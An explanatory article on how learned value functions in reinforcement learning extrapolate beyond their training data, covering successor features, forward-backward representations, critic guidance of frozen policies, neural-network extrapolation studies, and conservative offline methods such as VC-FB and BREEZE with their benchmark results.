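# How learned value functions extrapolate beyond their training data

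## Value functions and how they guide action without retraining

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act from numerical rewards. A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward the agent can expect from a given situation. Most systems use it during training to decide which actions the agent should take more often. A trained value function can also guide a finished policy during use, without further training of either. This second use depends on the estimates staying accurate in situations unlike those in the training data.

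### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in a state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r. The policy, written π, is the rule that picks the actions, and the dynamics are the rule that governs how the state changes. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less, so a reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ^k.

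V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in state s and follows π. Q(s, a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action a and then follows π. By the Bellman equation, Q(s, a) equals the expected value of r + γV(s′).

In a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, an agent steps left or right. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Under the policy "always go right", cell 4 has value 1, cell 3 has 0.9, cell 2 has 0.81 and cell 1 has 0.729. At cell 3, going right to cell 4 has Q = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while going left to cell 2 has Q = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. A greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest Q, therefore goes right without looking any further ahead. The values also encode temporal distance, the number of steps still to go, since each extra step multiplies the value by 0.9.

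### Learning values from recordings

A table can store a value for each of five cells, but not for every possible set of joint angles or camera image, so a neural network replaces the table. The network returns a value for every input, including inputs unlike its training data.

One way to train the network is to play each episode to its end and add up the rewards. Another, bootstrapping, needs only a single step. For a step from s to s′ with reward r, the training target for Q(s, a) is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. In the corridor, with every estimate at zero, the step from cell 4 to cell 5 gives a target of 1. Once the network has learned that value, the step from 3 to 4 gives a target of 0.9, and so the reward reaches the estimates for earlier cells one cell at a time.

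Because the target contains the network's own estimate, an error in one estimate can spread to another. Suppose the network wrongly returns 3 for going left at cell 4. The maximum is then 3, so the target for going right at cell 3 becomes 2.7, three times the true value. An agent that is free to experiment would try going left, find no reward there and correct the estimate.

Offline reinforcement learning removes that correction, because the agent learns from a fixed set of steps recorded by another controller and makes no trials of its own. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) gives a practical reason for learning this way, which is that trial and error is costly or dangerous in health care, industrial control and driving. The method is attractive because bootstrapping can join recordings. If one recording runs from cell 1 to cell 3 and another from cell 3 to cell 5, bootstrapping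 passes the value of cell 5 back through cell 3 to cell 1, although no recording covers the whole route. But a policy that improves on the recorded behaviour has to depart from it, and it then relies on value estimates for situations with little recorded data. Coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible states, actions and goals the data contains, therefore matters a great deal.

### One model for many tasks

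A value function learned this way applies to only one reward. If the prize moves from cell 5 to cell 2, the old Q still directs the agent to cell 5. Researchers have found three main ways to use one trained model for a new task.

The simplest approach is to give the network the goal as an input. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single network V(s, g) to cover many goals g. They factored observed values into one vector for the state and another for the goal, learned to predict both vectors, and showed that the result could generalise to goals absent from training. In the corridor, V(1, 5) would be 0.729 and V(1, 3) would be 0.9. Existing recordings can supply the training goals. In hindsight experience replay, which Jeen describes, the learner treats the last state of each recording as though it had been the goal all along. According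 to Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, this kind of generalisation relies on the network's ability to interpolate between task descriptions, which is a reason to be cautious about goals far from the training ones. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, also point out that a model built for reaching goal states cannot handle a dense reward, which is given at many states, such as a reward for walking speed.

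Successor features handle such rewards by splitting "what will happen" from "how much it is worth". Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for a step as φ·w, where φ is a list of features of that step and w gives the weight of each. Let F(s, a) be the expected discounted total of each feature after action a under a fixed policy. (Many papers write ψ for this.) Because w is the same at every step, it comes out of the sum, and

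Q(s, a) = F(s, a)·w.

The corridor can be described with two features, "enters cell 5" and "enters cell 2". For an agent that starts in cell 1 and always goes right, F is (0.729, 1). With w = (1, 0), the value is 0.729, as before. If a new task also gives a reward of −0.5 for entering cell 2, then w = (1, −0.5) and the value is 0.229, with no new learning. Barreto and colleagues compare w to the taste of an animal that is hungry one day and thirsty the next.

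F gives the value of the old policy on the new task, and the old policy may be a poor one. With a charge of 2 at cell 2, "always go right" is worth −1.271, and the agent would do better to stay at cell 1. Barreto and colleagues therefore keep F for several policies, use the new w to compute each action's value under each policy, and take the action with the highest value. They prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best one in the collection by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in the Q values. At γ = 0.9, the shortfall can be as large as 20 times that error. Borsa and colleagues replace the finite collection with a continuous family of policies by giving F an extra input, a vector z that represents both a set of weights and the policy that should be best under them.

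This approach still needs features, and Touati and colleagues tried ten ways of learning them. Features derived from the Laplacian of the environment's transitions did well, while most of the others gave inconsistent results. The Laplacian features vary smoothly between states a few steps apart.

The forward-backward (FB) representation, which Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced, learns the features and their totals together. It starts from the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of future visits to s′ after action a in state s. For any reward, Q(s, a) is the sum over all s′ of M(s, a, s′) r(s′). FB approximates M by a product,

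M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is the share of s′ in the training data. F summarises where the agent is heading and B summarises how a state can be reached. Put the product into the sum, and everything that involves the reward collects into one vector:

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·z, with z = the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the stored states.

This z, the task vector, is the average over stored states of each state's B multiplied by the reward that the new task assigns to that state. If the store holds the five corridor cells equally often, a reward of 1 at cell 5 and a penalty of 0.5 at cell 2 give z = [B(5) − 0.5 B(2)]/5. For a single goal state, z can be set to that state's B, because rescaling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

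Training also produces a policy for each z, defined as the one that picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. When z is computed from a reward, that product is the policy's own Q for the reward, so the policy is greedy with respect to its own Q and therefore optimal. Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact FB representation gives the optimal policy for every bounded reward. If the FB product has an average error of ε, the policy's return falls short of optimal by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward.

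In practice, FB models are approximate. Their vectors have a finite length, and they treat any part of the reward that does not correlate with B as zero. Touati and Ollivier observed that rewards blurred locally while long-range behaviour survived. F and B are also learned by bootstrapping, so they share its weakness. Training draws task vectors at random from a chosen distribution, which is why *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes the method as only "pseudo reward-free". As Jeen notes, the approximate guarantee therefore covers a new task if its z lies within that distribution.

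Empirical results are good within these limits. Touati and colleagues found that, given a good set of recordings, FB reached 85% of the score of agents trained offline with the reward known. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, report that a simpler variant improves zero-shot performance by 24% on average over ten control domains. However, *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) argues that there is no reason to expect FB features to be optimal when the likely tasks are known beforehand. It also stresses that the scheme assumes the reward is fully known at the time of use.

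### Guiding a frozen policy

The FB scheme trains the policy and the values together. Guidance applies to a policy that was trained separately, perhaps to imitate human demonstrations, and that nobody wants to retrain. A value function that scores the policy's proposed actions is called a critic, and it can change the policy's behaviour in two ways.

In best-of-N selection, the frozen policy proposes N actions for the current state, the critic computes Q for each, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score. This suits robots, whose continuous actions can't all be listed, and it limits the search to actions the policy is likely to produce. A larger N makes it more likely that the candidates include a very good action, but also that the agent picks an action whose Q the critic has overestimated.

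Gradient guidance adjusts a proposal instead of choosing between several. The critic is a differentiable network, so one can compute the direction in which a small change of the action raises Q fastest, and then shift the action that way:

a ← a + η ∇Q(s, a),

where the gradient is with respect to the action and η sets the size of the step. Jeen describes the same gradient at work in TD3, a standard training algorithm, where it changes the weights of the policy. Guidance applies it to the action and leaves the weights alone. It can reach actions that the policy would never have proposed, but it asks more of the critic, because the slope of Q has to be right between and beyond the recorded actions.

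Best-of-N selection asks for surprisingly little. Suppose that a policy makes three proposals and two critics score them.

| Proposal | True Q | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 45 | 0.84 |
| b | 0.85 | 12 | 0.86 |
| c | 0.40 | −3 | 0.41 |

Critic A picks the best action despite very inaccurate reward estimates. Critic B's estimates are never off by more than 0.06, but it picks the second-best action. This mistake loses only 0.05 in reward because the two actions are nearly equal in value. Selection depends only on how a critic ranks the actions, so applying any increasing function to the scores changes nothing, and neither does an error that adds the same amount to every action's score in a given state. Average error is therefore a poor measure of how useful a critic is for selection. Small errors do help, though, because a critic cannot reverse the order of two actions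 whose true values differ by more than twice its largest error.

The magnitude of a critic's scores matters when they are used for anything other than ranking actions from a single state. A bootstrapped target uses the size of the next estimate, so Critic A would produce very poor targets. In gradient guidance, stretching the scores preserves the direction of each step but changes its length. A V critic compares the different states that the proposed actions would lead to, so an error that varies from state to state no longer cancels.

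### What can change between training and use

A value function can be out-of-distribution, that is, face inputs unlike its training data, in at least eight respects:

- the actions, when the agent needs a score for something the recordings never show in that state;
- the guided policy, when a critic trained on one system's behaviour ranks the proposals of another;
- the goals, or more generally the reward, in an otherwise familiar environment;
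- the distance, when the goal lies more steps away than any goal in training;
- the size of the problem, with more objects or more subtasks than before;
- the physics, when a heavier load or a slippery floor gives the same action a different effect;
- the scene or the body, when a camera shows a new room or a new robot;
- the subject matter, when a value function for text moves from one field of questions to another.

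*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that recurs in this research, tests whether offline agents can join pieces of different recordings to reach goals up to about 3,000 steps away. It provides 85 datasets without rewards, from eight types of simulated environment. Each task has five fixed pairs of start and goal, and the score is the average success rate over them.

In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) built ExORL by running nine exploration methods without a task reward on simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, then adding rewards for particular tasks. On a two-legged walker, a standard algorithm trained on such data scored on average 106% higher across four tasks than when trained on recordings of an agent that had trained only to stand.

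"Zero-shot" means that a model faces something new without further training, but authors differ on what can be new. For Touati and colleagues, only the reward changes, and the agent may not learn or plan once it knows the task. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term in the same way. Jeen also includes changes in dynamics, which he illustrates with a thermostat. A controller trained to hold a building at 22°C faces a new task if it must hold 18°C instead, and new dynamics if it must hold 22°C in a different building. The 85% figure for FB is evidence only about new tasks in an unchanged environment.

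A benchmark's name is not enough to establish whether a value function can handle new goals. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) runs its experiments on OGBench's single-task variants, which label the recordings with rewards for one fixed goal before training starts. A high score there shows skill at offline learning over long tasks, but not that the value function would work for a goal it wasn't trained on.

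## What neural networks predict outside their training data

When a critic evaluates situations unlike any in its training data, its errors are fairly regular. Research on neural networks, most of it outside reinforcement learning, has found that predictions either continue the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line or drift towards a constant.

### Continuing in a straight line

Many networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the only input is a position x in a corridor, the output of a unit that computes max(0, x − 4) is 0 up to position 4 and then rises in a straight line. The network adds up many such bent lines, and the bends let it follow a curve. Because the number of bends is finite, the network's output is a straight line beyond the last one.

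This argument doesn't establish where the last bend lies. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that the output usually becomes straight soon after the data ends. Their proof covers an idealised two-layer ReLU network that is infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps to reduce the squared error. Along any direction from the origin (the point where every input is 0), the slope of the output approaches a fixed value that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within ε of that value at a distance of order 1/ε.

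They then tested ordinary networks, using more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each, they picked 5,000 random directions, took 100 predictions along each direction from the edge of the data to ten times the training range beyond it, and fitted a straight line to them. In more than 96% of cases, the line explained over 99% of the variation. Because the points reach so far out, a slight bend just past the edge would barely lower that figure, so it is better evidence about predictions far from the data than about those just outside it.

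Extrapolating in a straight line is correct only if the true function is also straight. With training inputs between −1 and 1 and test inputs as large as 10, the networks failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of absolute values, which is linear along every direction from the origin.

Even when the target function is linear, how well a network extrapolates depends on its training data. Xu and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, their idealised network learns a linear function everywhere if the training data covers all directions from the origin. When they held one input at 0.1 throughout training, or allowed some inputs only positive values, the errors were much larger. Robot recordings in which the gripper always moves at the same height would have the same gap, because they don't show how the output should change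 with height.

Linear extrapolation is a property of ReLU networks, and other activation functions give networks a different inductive bias. The tanh function, for example, flattens out at both ends. Tanh networks extrapolated well when the target was also a tanh curve and the training range included its flat parts, but not on other targets.

### Drifting towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied high-dimensional inputs, such as images and text. As these inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved towards what the paper calls the optimal constant solution, which is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network could not see its input. This is the average of the training labels for a network trained on squared error, and the frequency of each class in the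 training data for a classifier.

The experiments used eight datasets and three loss functions. The data changed, for example, from photographs to sketches or from one country's skin images to another's. Kang and colleagues measured the size of each change by training a small classifier to tell the new data from the old. The classifier scores 0.5 if it can't tell them apart and 1 if it always can. The higher this score, the closer the predictions were to the constant. Some of the networks also predicted a variance for their answers, and that variance grew, which suggests that the outputs weren't simply shrinking towards zero.

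Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming features by a matrix of weights and then adds biases, which are learned numbers that don't depend on the input. Training aligns the weights with the directions in which the training features vary. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication returns smaller numbers. The signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage on rotated digits and noisy photographs. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, the network's output was close to the optimal constant. Their theory is narrower than their experiments because it assumes binary classification, deep ReLU networks, and inputs of bounded size.

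In one of the paper's experiments, a network learned something close to a value function. It was given small photographs from ten classes and predicted the reward for each of eleven actions: naming one of the ten classes or abstaining. A correct name earned 1, a wrong one earned −4 and abstaining earned 0. Naming any given class is right one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the photographs became noisier, the predictions moved towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and the agent abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training. However, the task was a single decision with no later states, and the paper leaves Q-learning, the standard bootstrapped method, to future work.

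The drift toward a constant has exceptions. Kang and colleagues altered images of digits along the gradient of the classifier's loss, a standard way to make a classifier fail. These adversarial images produced larger features than normal images did, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened when a network that estimated people's ages received photographs with impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. The network predicted higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

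### Why the two findings need not conflict

The two sets of experiments changed the inputs in different ways. Xu and colleagues used at most 32 input variables and increased their values. Kang and colleagues changed the content of images and text, for example from photographs to sketches. The linearity theorem also allows constant predictions, since a constant is a straight line with a slope of zero.

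Extrapolation also depends on architecture. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) says that predictions become extreme, but makes this claim only for regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers (layers that rescale the features inside a network). A classifier's probabilities cannot become extreme in this way because they must stay between 0 and 1. Normalisation probably doesn't cause the drift towards a constant prediction, though, because Kang and colleagues found similar shrinkage in networks with and without it. *Exactness at Inference* also argues that a constant prediction is in one respect more dangerous than an extreme one, because a plausible middling number arouses less suspicion.

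Neither pattern means extrapolation must fail. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives how far beyond the training region a prediction can remain stable, which depends on how regular the target function is. It also cites work in scientific computing in which trained networks extrapolated much further than pessimistic guarantees suggest.

### The corridor beyond its training data

In a long corridor with a goal of value 1 at position 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, the true value at position x is 0.9^x. Suppose a network is trained on positions 1 to 10 and fits them perfectly. At position 10, the value is 0.349 and the slope is about −0.037 per position. If the network extrapolates linearly from there, it predicts 0.349 − 20 × 0.0367 ≈ −0.39 at position 30, where the true value is about 0.04. If it instead returns the average of its training values, it predicts about 0.59.

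The second half of the table repeats the calculation with the goal at position 15 and the same training positions.

| Goal | Position | True value | Straight line | Training average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 30 | 0.04 | −0.39 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 20 | 0.59 | 1.21 | 0.38 |
| 15 | 30 | 0.21 | 1.83 | 0.38 |

With the goal at 0, the line gives negative values, which are impossible in a corridor without penalties. But it keeps the positions in the right order, so a greedy agent at position 30 still walks towards the goal. The constant gives positions 29 and 31 the same value. It also overrates unfamiliar positions. Position 30 gets 0.59 and position 10 gets its correct 0.35, so a critic would rank position 30 higher even though it is 20 steps further from the goal.

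With the goal at 15, the training values rise towards the goal, and the line keeps rising past it. An agent that starts at position 5 still reaches the goal, since the estimates increase all the way there and the episode ends on arrival, but an agent that starts at position 20 walks away from it. Even the exponential that fits the training values exactly has this problem, and its estimate of 1.69 at position 20 is worse than the line's. The true values turn down at 15, and predicting that from positions 1 to 10 would require extra information, such as that no value can exceed 1.

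Some evidence suggests that real agents perform poorly after this kind of change. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) tested 16 agents trained to balance a pole on a moving cart by putting the cart on a much longer platform in a different place. Eleven earned low to mediocre rewards. The test measured the agents' behaviour, not value estimates, so it doesn't show whether linear or constant extrapolation was responsible.

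None of these experiments used a critic to guide a frozen policy, so the consequences for guidance have to be inferred. In best-of-N selection, a critic that extrapolates linearly should still rank the proposals correctly as long as the trend at the edge of the data holds. A critic that has drifted to a constant scores all proposals nearly the same, so small leftover differences determine which one is selected. The agent then does roughly what it would have done without guidance, which is a fairly mild failure. If the critic has a separate output for each action, as in the abstaining experiment, it would instead drift to the same ranking of actions in every unfamiliar state.

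Gradient guidance looks riskier. If Q extrapolates as a straight line, its slope is the same everywhere, so repeated steps keep pushing the action away from the data. A constant Q has no slope and would leave the action unchanged. But it may offer little protection against a search that follows the critic's own gradient, because that search is much like the procedure that produces adversarial images, which were an exception to the drift toward a constant. If the critic is still learning, bootstrapping can also spread such errors to other states.

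### Building the non-linear step into the network

Some networks solve problems much larger than those they were trained on, which is puzzling if ReLU networks can only continue straight lines. Most examples are graph neural networks, which store a list of numbers for each node of a graph. A small learned network, shared by all nodes, updates each node's list several times using the lists of neighbouring nodes.

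Xu and colleagues explain this with the shortest-path problem, which is also the problem of finding a temporal distance if each edge of the graph is one step. The Bellman-Ford algorithm solves it by repeating one update:

d_k(u) = min over neighbours v of [d_{k−1}(v) + w(v, u)],

where d_k(u) is the shortest distance to node u within k steps and w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v to u. Suppose u has two neighbours, one at distance 3 along an edge of length 6 and the other at distance 7 along an edge of length 1. The candidates are 9 and 8, and the minimum is 8. If every length is ten times greater, the candidates are 90 and 80, and the same two operations give 80. The addition is linear, so a ReLU network that learned it on small numbers can continue it to large ones. The minimum is not linear.

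A standard graph network sums the contributions of a node's neighbours. When the task requires a minimum over the neighbours instead, the network's learned parts have to approximate it, and the approximation fails outside the training range. If the designer replaces the sum with a minimum, the learned part only has to add two numbers.

This match between a network and an algorithm is called algorithmic alignment. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) defines a network with M learned parts as aligned with an algorithm if it meets two conditions. First, replacing the learned parts with some set of M functions makes the network carry out the algorithm. Second, M times the number of examples needed to learn the hardest of these functions is no more than the number available. These conditions are enough for the network to generalize to new cases that resemble the training data. For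 extrapolation, Xu and colleagues propose that the functions should also be linear.

The test of this idea used 10,000 training graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths from 1 to 5. The test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes and, in the harder version, edge lengths up to 10. Networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated well, and those with a sum did not. The choice mattered less on graphs like the training ones. The start and the target were never more than three edges apart, because the network made only three rounds of updates. The result covers bigger graphs and longer edges, but not paths with more edges.

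Even with the right architecture, the networks still needed varied training data. Errors rose when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense. A simpler task was to find the largest number of connections that any node in a graph has. Networks trained on rings did poorly at this because every node in a ring has exactly two connections.

Researchers can also compute the non-linear step beforehand and supply the result as an input. Xu and colleagues trained a graph network to predict the motion of three simulated stars at least 30 metres apart, then tested it on stars 1 to 20 metres apart. Gravity is not linear in distance, and the network predicted poorly. It did better once they supplied the gravitational term for each pair of stars as an input, even though the network already had the masses and positions needed to compute that term.

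Fitting the training graphs does not guarantee accurate predictions on other graphs. Jegelka reports a theorem that if every test graph contains a node whose surroundings never occur in training, some graph network solves all the training graphs perfectly but is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount on every test graph. The theorem shows that such a network exists, not that training will find it. Which solution training finds depends on the inductive biases of the architecture, the loss and the training method.

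This idea applies naturally to value functions. The update for an optimal value takes a maximum over actions of r + γV(s′). The expression inside the maximum is linear in V, so the non-linear step is known in advance, and some architectures for goal-conditioned values build in related structure. But the graph networks in these experiments were also given the graph. A robot with a camera has no map of which states lead to which, and if it learns one from recordings, the map will lack any transitions missing from those recordings.

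## Unseen actions: agents pre-trained on narrow data

Missing transitions also cause trouble for the forward-backward (FB) representation, because it learns by bootstrapping. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2024) studied how badly FB performs when the recordings are few or lack variety. Such data is normal outside research, where most logs come from a controller that did one job and didn't explore. The environment and its physics stay the same, but in some states the agent needs values for actions that were never recorded there.

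### How one overestimate spreads

The bootstrapped target for a recorded step uses the estimate for the highest-valued action in the next state, s′. A finite set of recordings may not include that action in s′, in which case no recorded outcome can correct its estimate.

Taking the maximum turns ordinary errors into overestimates. Suppose that three unseen actions in s′ are each worth 0.5, and that the network estimates them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The estimates are right on average, but their maximum is 0.5 too high. With a discount of 0.9, this adds 0.45 to the target one step earlier and about 0.41 to the target two steps earlier. Ten steps back, the error is 0.17, or 0.41 with the discount of 0.98 that Jeen and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

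Those figures are for a single error. If the maximum adds a new error of 0.5 at every state, the total error approaches 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 5 at a discount of 0.9 and 25 at 0.98. As with gradient guidance, the drift towards a constant may offer little protection, because training selects the actions with the highest estimates.

In FB, the same problem arises for every task at once. For a recorded step, its loss is

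[F(s, a, z)·B(s₊) − γ F̄(s′, π_z(s′), z)·B̄(s₊)]² − 2 F(s, a, z)·B(s′),

where s₊ is another stored state, drawn at random, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the two networks. The squared term brings the predicted visits to s₊ into line with the prediction from one step later. The last term raises the predicted visits to the state that the controller actually reached. The weak point is π_z(s′), the next action chosen by the policy for task vector z, since training pushes that policy towards whichever action has the highest F·z. Each z has its own policy, so the networks absorb the errors of a whole family of policies.

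In a simulated maze, Jeen and colleagues found that predicted values rose when they trained agents on fewer recorded steps or replaced varied recordings with random movements. The policies' actual returns were low, so the higher values were overestimates.

### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Researchers had already encountered this problem in single-task offline learning. Jeen's thesis, which includes the FB study, describes two of their remedies. The first, from Fujimoto and colleagues in 2019, restricts the choice of actions. It trains a model to imitate the recorded controller, draws n actions from that model, adjusts each by at most Φ and takes the highest estimated value among them. With n = 1 and Φ = 0 the agent only imitates, and increasing n and Φ moves it towards ordinary reinforcement learning.

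In 2020, Kumar and colleagues introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty lowers the highest value estimates in each recorded state and raises the estimates for the recorded actions.

Jeen and colleagues carried this penalty over to FB by replacing Q with F·z. The loss of their value-conservative version, VC-FB, can be written as

α · { E[log Σ_a exp(F(s, a, z)·z)] − E[F(s, a, z)·z] } + the FB loss.

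The first average is over recorded states and task vectors, and the second also uses the action recorded in each state. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a state has one recorded action, estimated at 1, and two unseen actions, estimated at 2 and 0. The smooth maximum is 2.41, so the expression in braces is 1.41. Minimizing this expression lowers the higher unseen estimate more, with a weight of 0.67 compared with 0.09 for the other, and raises the recorded action's estimate with a weight of 0.76.

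CQL does this for one task, whereas VC-FB has to do it for all of them. At each training step, VC-FB draws half of its task vectors uniformly from the surface of a sphere and uses the B vectors of stored states for the other half. Because the actions are continuous, it can't sum over all of them, so it estimates the sum from a few samples. It draws some uniformly from all possible actions and the rest from the current policy's actions in the present state and the next one. More samples generally improved the scores, but Jeen and colleagues kept the number small to save computing time.

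Fixed values of α gave fragile results, so α was adjusted during training instead. If the gap in estimated value between the sought-out actions and the recorded ones stays below a set threshold, α falls towards zero and the penalty disappears, but if the gap exceeds the threshold, α grows.

A second version, MC-FB, is conservative about the successor measure. It replaces F(s, a, z)·z with F(s, a, z)·B(s₊), which lowers the number of future visits that the model predicts after an unseen action. This lowers the action's value only if rewards are never negative, as Jeen and colleagues assume. In a task with penalties, predicting fewer visits to the penalised states would raise the action's estimated value.

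The penalty worked as intended in a small test by Jeen and colleagues. They took varied recordings from the maze and deleted every action that pushed left. The remaining data still contained what an agent needed to reach two goals from the upper left corner. FB overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither goal, while VC-FB reached both.

### Scores on small and large datasets

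The main experiments used ExORL, with 17 tasks across four simulated domains: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot, a robot arm and the maze. The recordings came from three sources: RND, which seeks out states where its predictions are poor; DIAYN, which learns a set of distinct skills; and an agent that acts at random. Jeen and colleagues drew 100,000 steps at random from each dataset.

The baselines for the conservative versions were plain FB, successor features built on the Laplacian, a goal-conditioned method called GC-IQL, and CQL. For tasks without a goal state, GC-IQL received the state with the highest reward as its goal. CQL had an advantage over the other methods because it trained separately on each task's reward. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. The most an agent can earn on a task is about 1,000.

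| Method | Trained on the task's reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian successor features | no | 92 |
| GC-IQL | no | 95 |
| FB | no | 99 |
| CQL | yes | 128 |
| MC-FB | no | 136 |
| VC-FB | no | 148 |

VC-FB scored about 50% higher than FB. It also beat CQL, which surprised Jeen and colleagues because they knew of no earlier case in which a multi-task offline agent had outperformed its single-task counterpart. VC-FB's lead over CQL may be partly due to tuning, since VC-FB adjusted its own α while CQL used a fixed one.

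All these scores also come from the best checkpoint, which the researchers found by testing the agents in the environment during training. Someone with only recordings could not choose a checkpoint this way.

The gain depended heavily on the data. On the RND sample, VC-FB scored 2.5 times as high as FB. On the DIAYN sample, FB scored higher than VC-FB on seven of the nine tasks for the walker and the four-legged robot, mostly by small margins. On the random sample, nearly every method did poorly.

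A random sample of steps from a large dataset keeps much of its variety. Logs from a controller with one job are more like D4RL, a second benchmark, whose recordings come from agents trained on a particular task. Jeen and colleagues tested whether FB models could perform that task. FB almost completely failed, with an aggregate score of 5, against 34 for VC-FB, 28 for MC-FB and 48 for CQL. The penalty made its largest relative difference here, though VC-FB and MC-FB still scored below CQL, the single-task method. Jeen and colleagues suspect that such narrow data needs more careful tuning of α.

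With the full ExORL datasets, the advantage almost vanished. FB scored 256, VC-FB 267 and MC-FB 271. More data from the same explorer makes it more likely that the policy's next action is in the dataset, so the penalty has less to correct. Jeen and colleagues conclude that conservatism does not reduce performance when the data is good.

Their detailed results are less reassuring for VC-FB. On the full DIAYN data, it scored well below FB on all five tasks for the four-legged robot, including rolling over (350 against 767) and jumping (234 against 628). MC-FB stayed close to FB on all five. These results come from three training runs with widely varying scores, but they show that an aggregate score can hide a substantial loss.

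The choice of task vectors also mattered. When Jeen and colleagues applied the penalty only to tasks of reaching a state in the dataset, the score on the small samples was 108, compared with 148 for VC-FB. They attribute the lower score to the states in a small dataset representing too few of the possible tasks.

### Keeping the policy near the data

Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the penalty only partly solves the problem. A successor measure counts future visits, so it can't be negative, but they found that trained FB models predicted many negative values for the walker, and others that were enormous. MC-FB's predictions were closer to a plausible range but still had large errors. Impossible values don't necessarily ruin the ranking of actions, but they are bad bootstrapping targets.

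The paper attributes the problem both to unseen actions and to networks too simple to represent so many tasks and policies. Making the original networks bigger did not help. The paper's method, BREEZE, makes three changes.

The first is a separate network V(s, z), trained only on recorded actions. Its loss penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates, by a factor of 99 in the ExORL experiments. With that factor, if a state has two equally common recorded actions worth 0.2 and 0.8, V settles at 0.794, close to the value of the better action. BREEZE adds a loss term whose target uses V(s′, z), so no unseen action enters the target.

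The second change restricts the policy. The ideal policy in BREEZE has the form

π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) exp{α[F(s, a, z)·z − V(s, z)]},

where μ is the recorded behaviour and α now controls how strongly the policy favours high values. An action that μ never takes has probability zero, however high its estimate. BREEZE approximates this policy with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action over several steps and can represent several quite different good actions in the same state. At the time of use, the policy proposes 32 or 64 actions in the ExORL tests and the agent takes the one with the highest F·z, which is best-of-N selection.

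Third, BREEZE uses attention-based networks for F and B.

Unseen actions are not entirely gone from training. The main FB loss still uses next actions that the policy proposes, and the term with V has a weight of 0.001 or less. Much of the protection therefore probably comes from a policy that stays close to the data.

Zheng and colleagues tested BREEZE on four ExORL datasets and three of the simulated bodies, but not the maze. The table gives plain averages over the twelve combinations. HILP, a rival method, arranges states so that distances between them reflect travel time.

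| Method | Full datasets | 100,000-step samples |
|---|---|---|
| FB | 366 | 193 |
| VC-FB | 341 | 211 |
| MC-FB | 368 | 198 |
| HILP | 413 | not tested |
| BREEZE | 442 | 311 |

BREEZE scored 21% higher than FB on the full datasets and 61% higher on the small samples, where it came first in eleven of the twelve combinations. The small-sample comparison does not include HILP, which came closest to BREEZE on the full datasets.

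The table also weakens two earlier findings. On small samples, VC-FB outperforms FB by only 9%, compared with about 31% using the plain averages from Jeen and colleagues. On the full data, VC-FB does worse than FB. The two studies used different sets of tasks and shared only some datasets, so neither refutes the other. But the claim that conservatism is harmless on good data looks better supported for MC-FB than for VC-FB.

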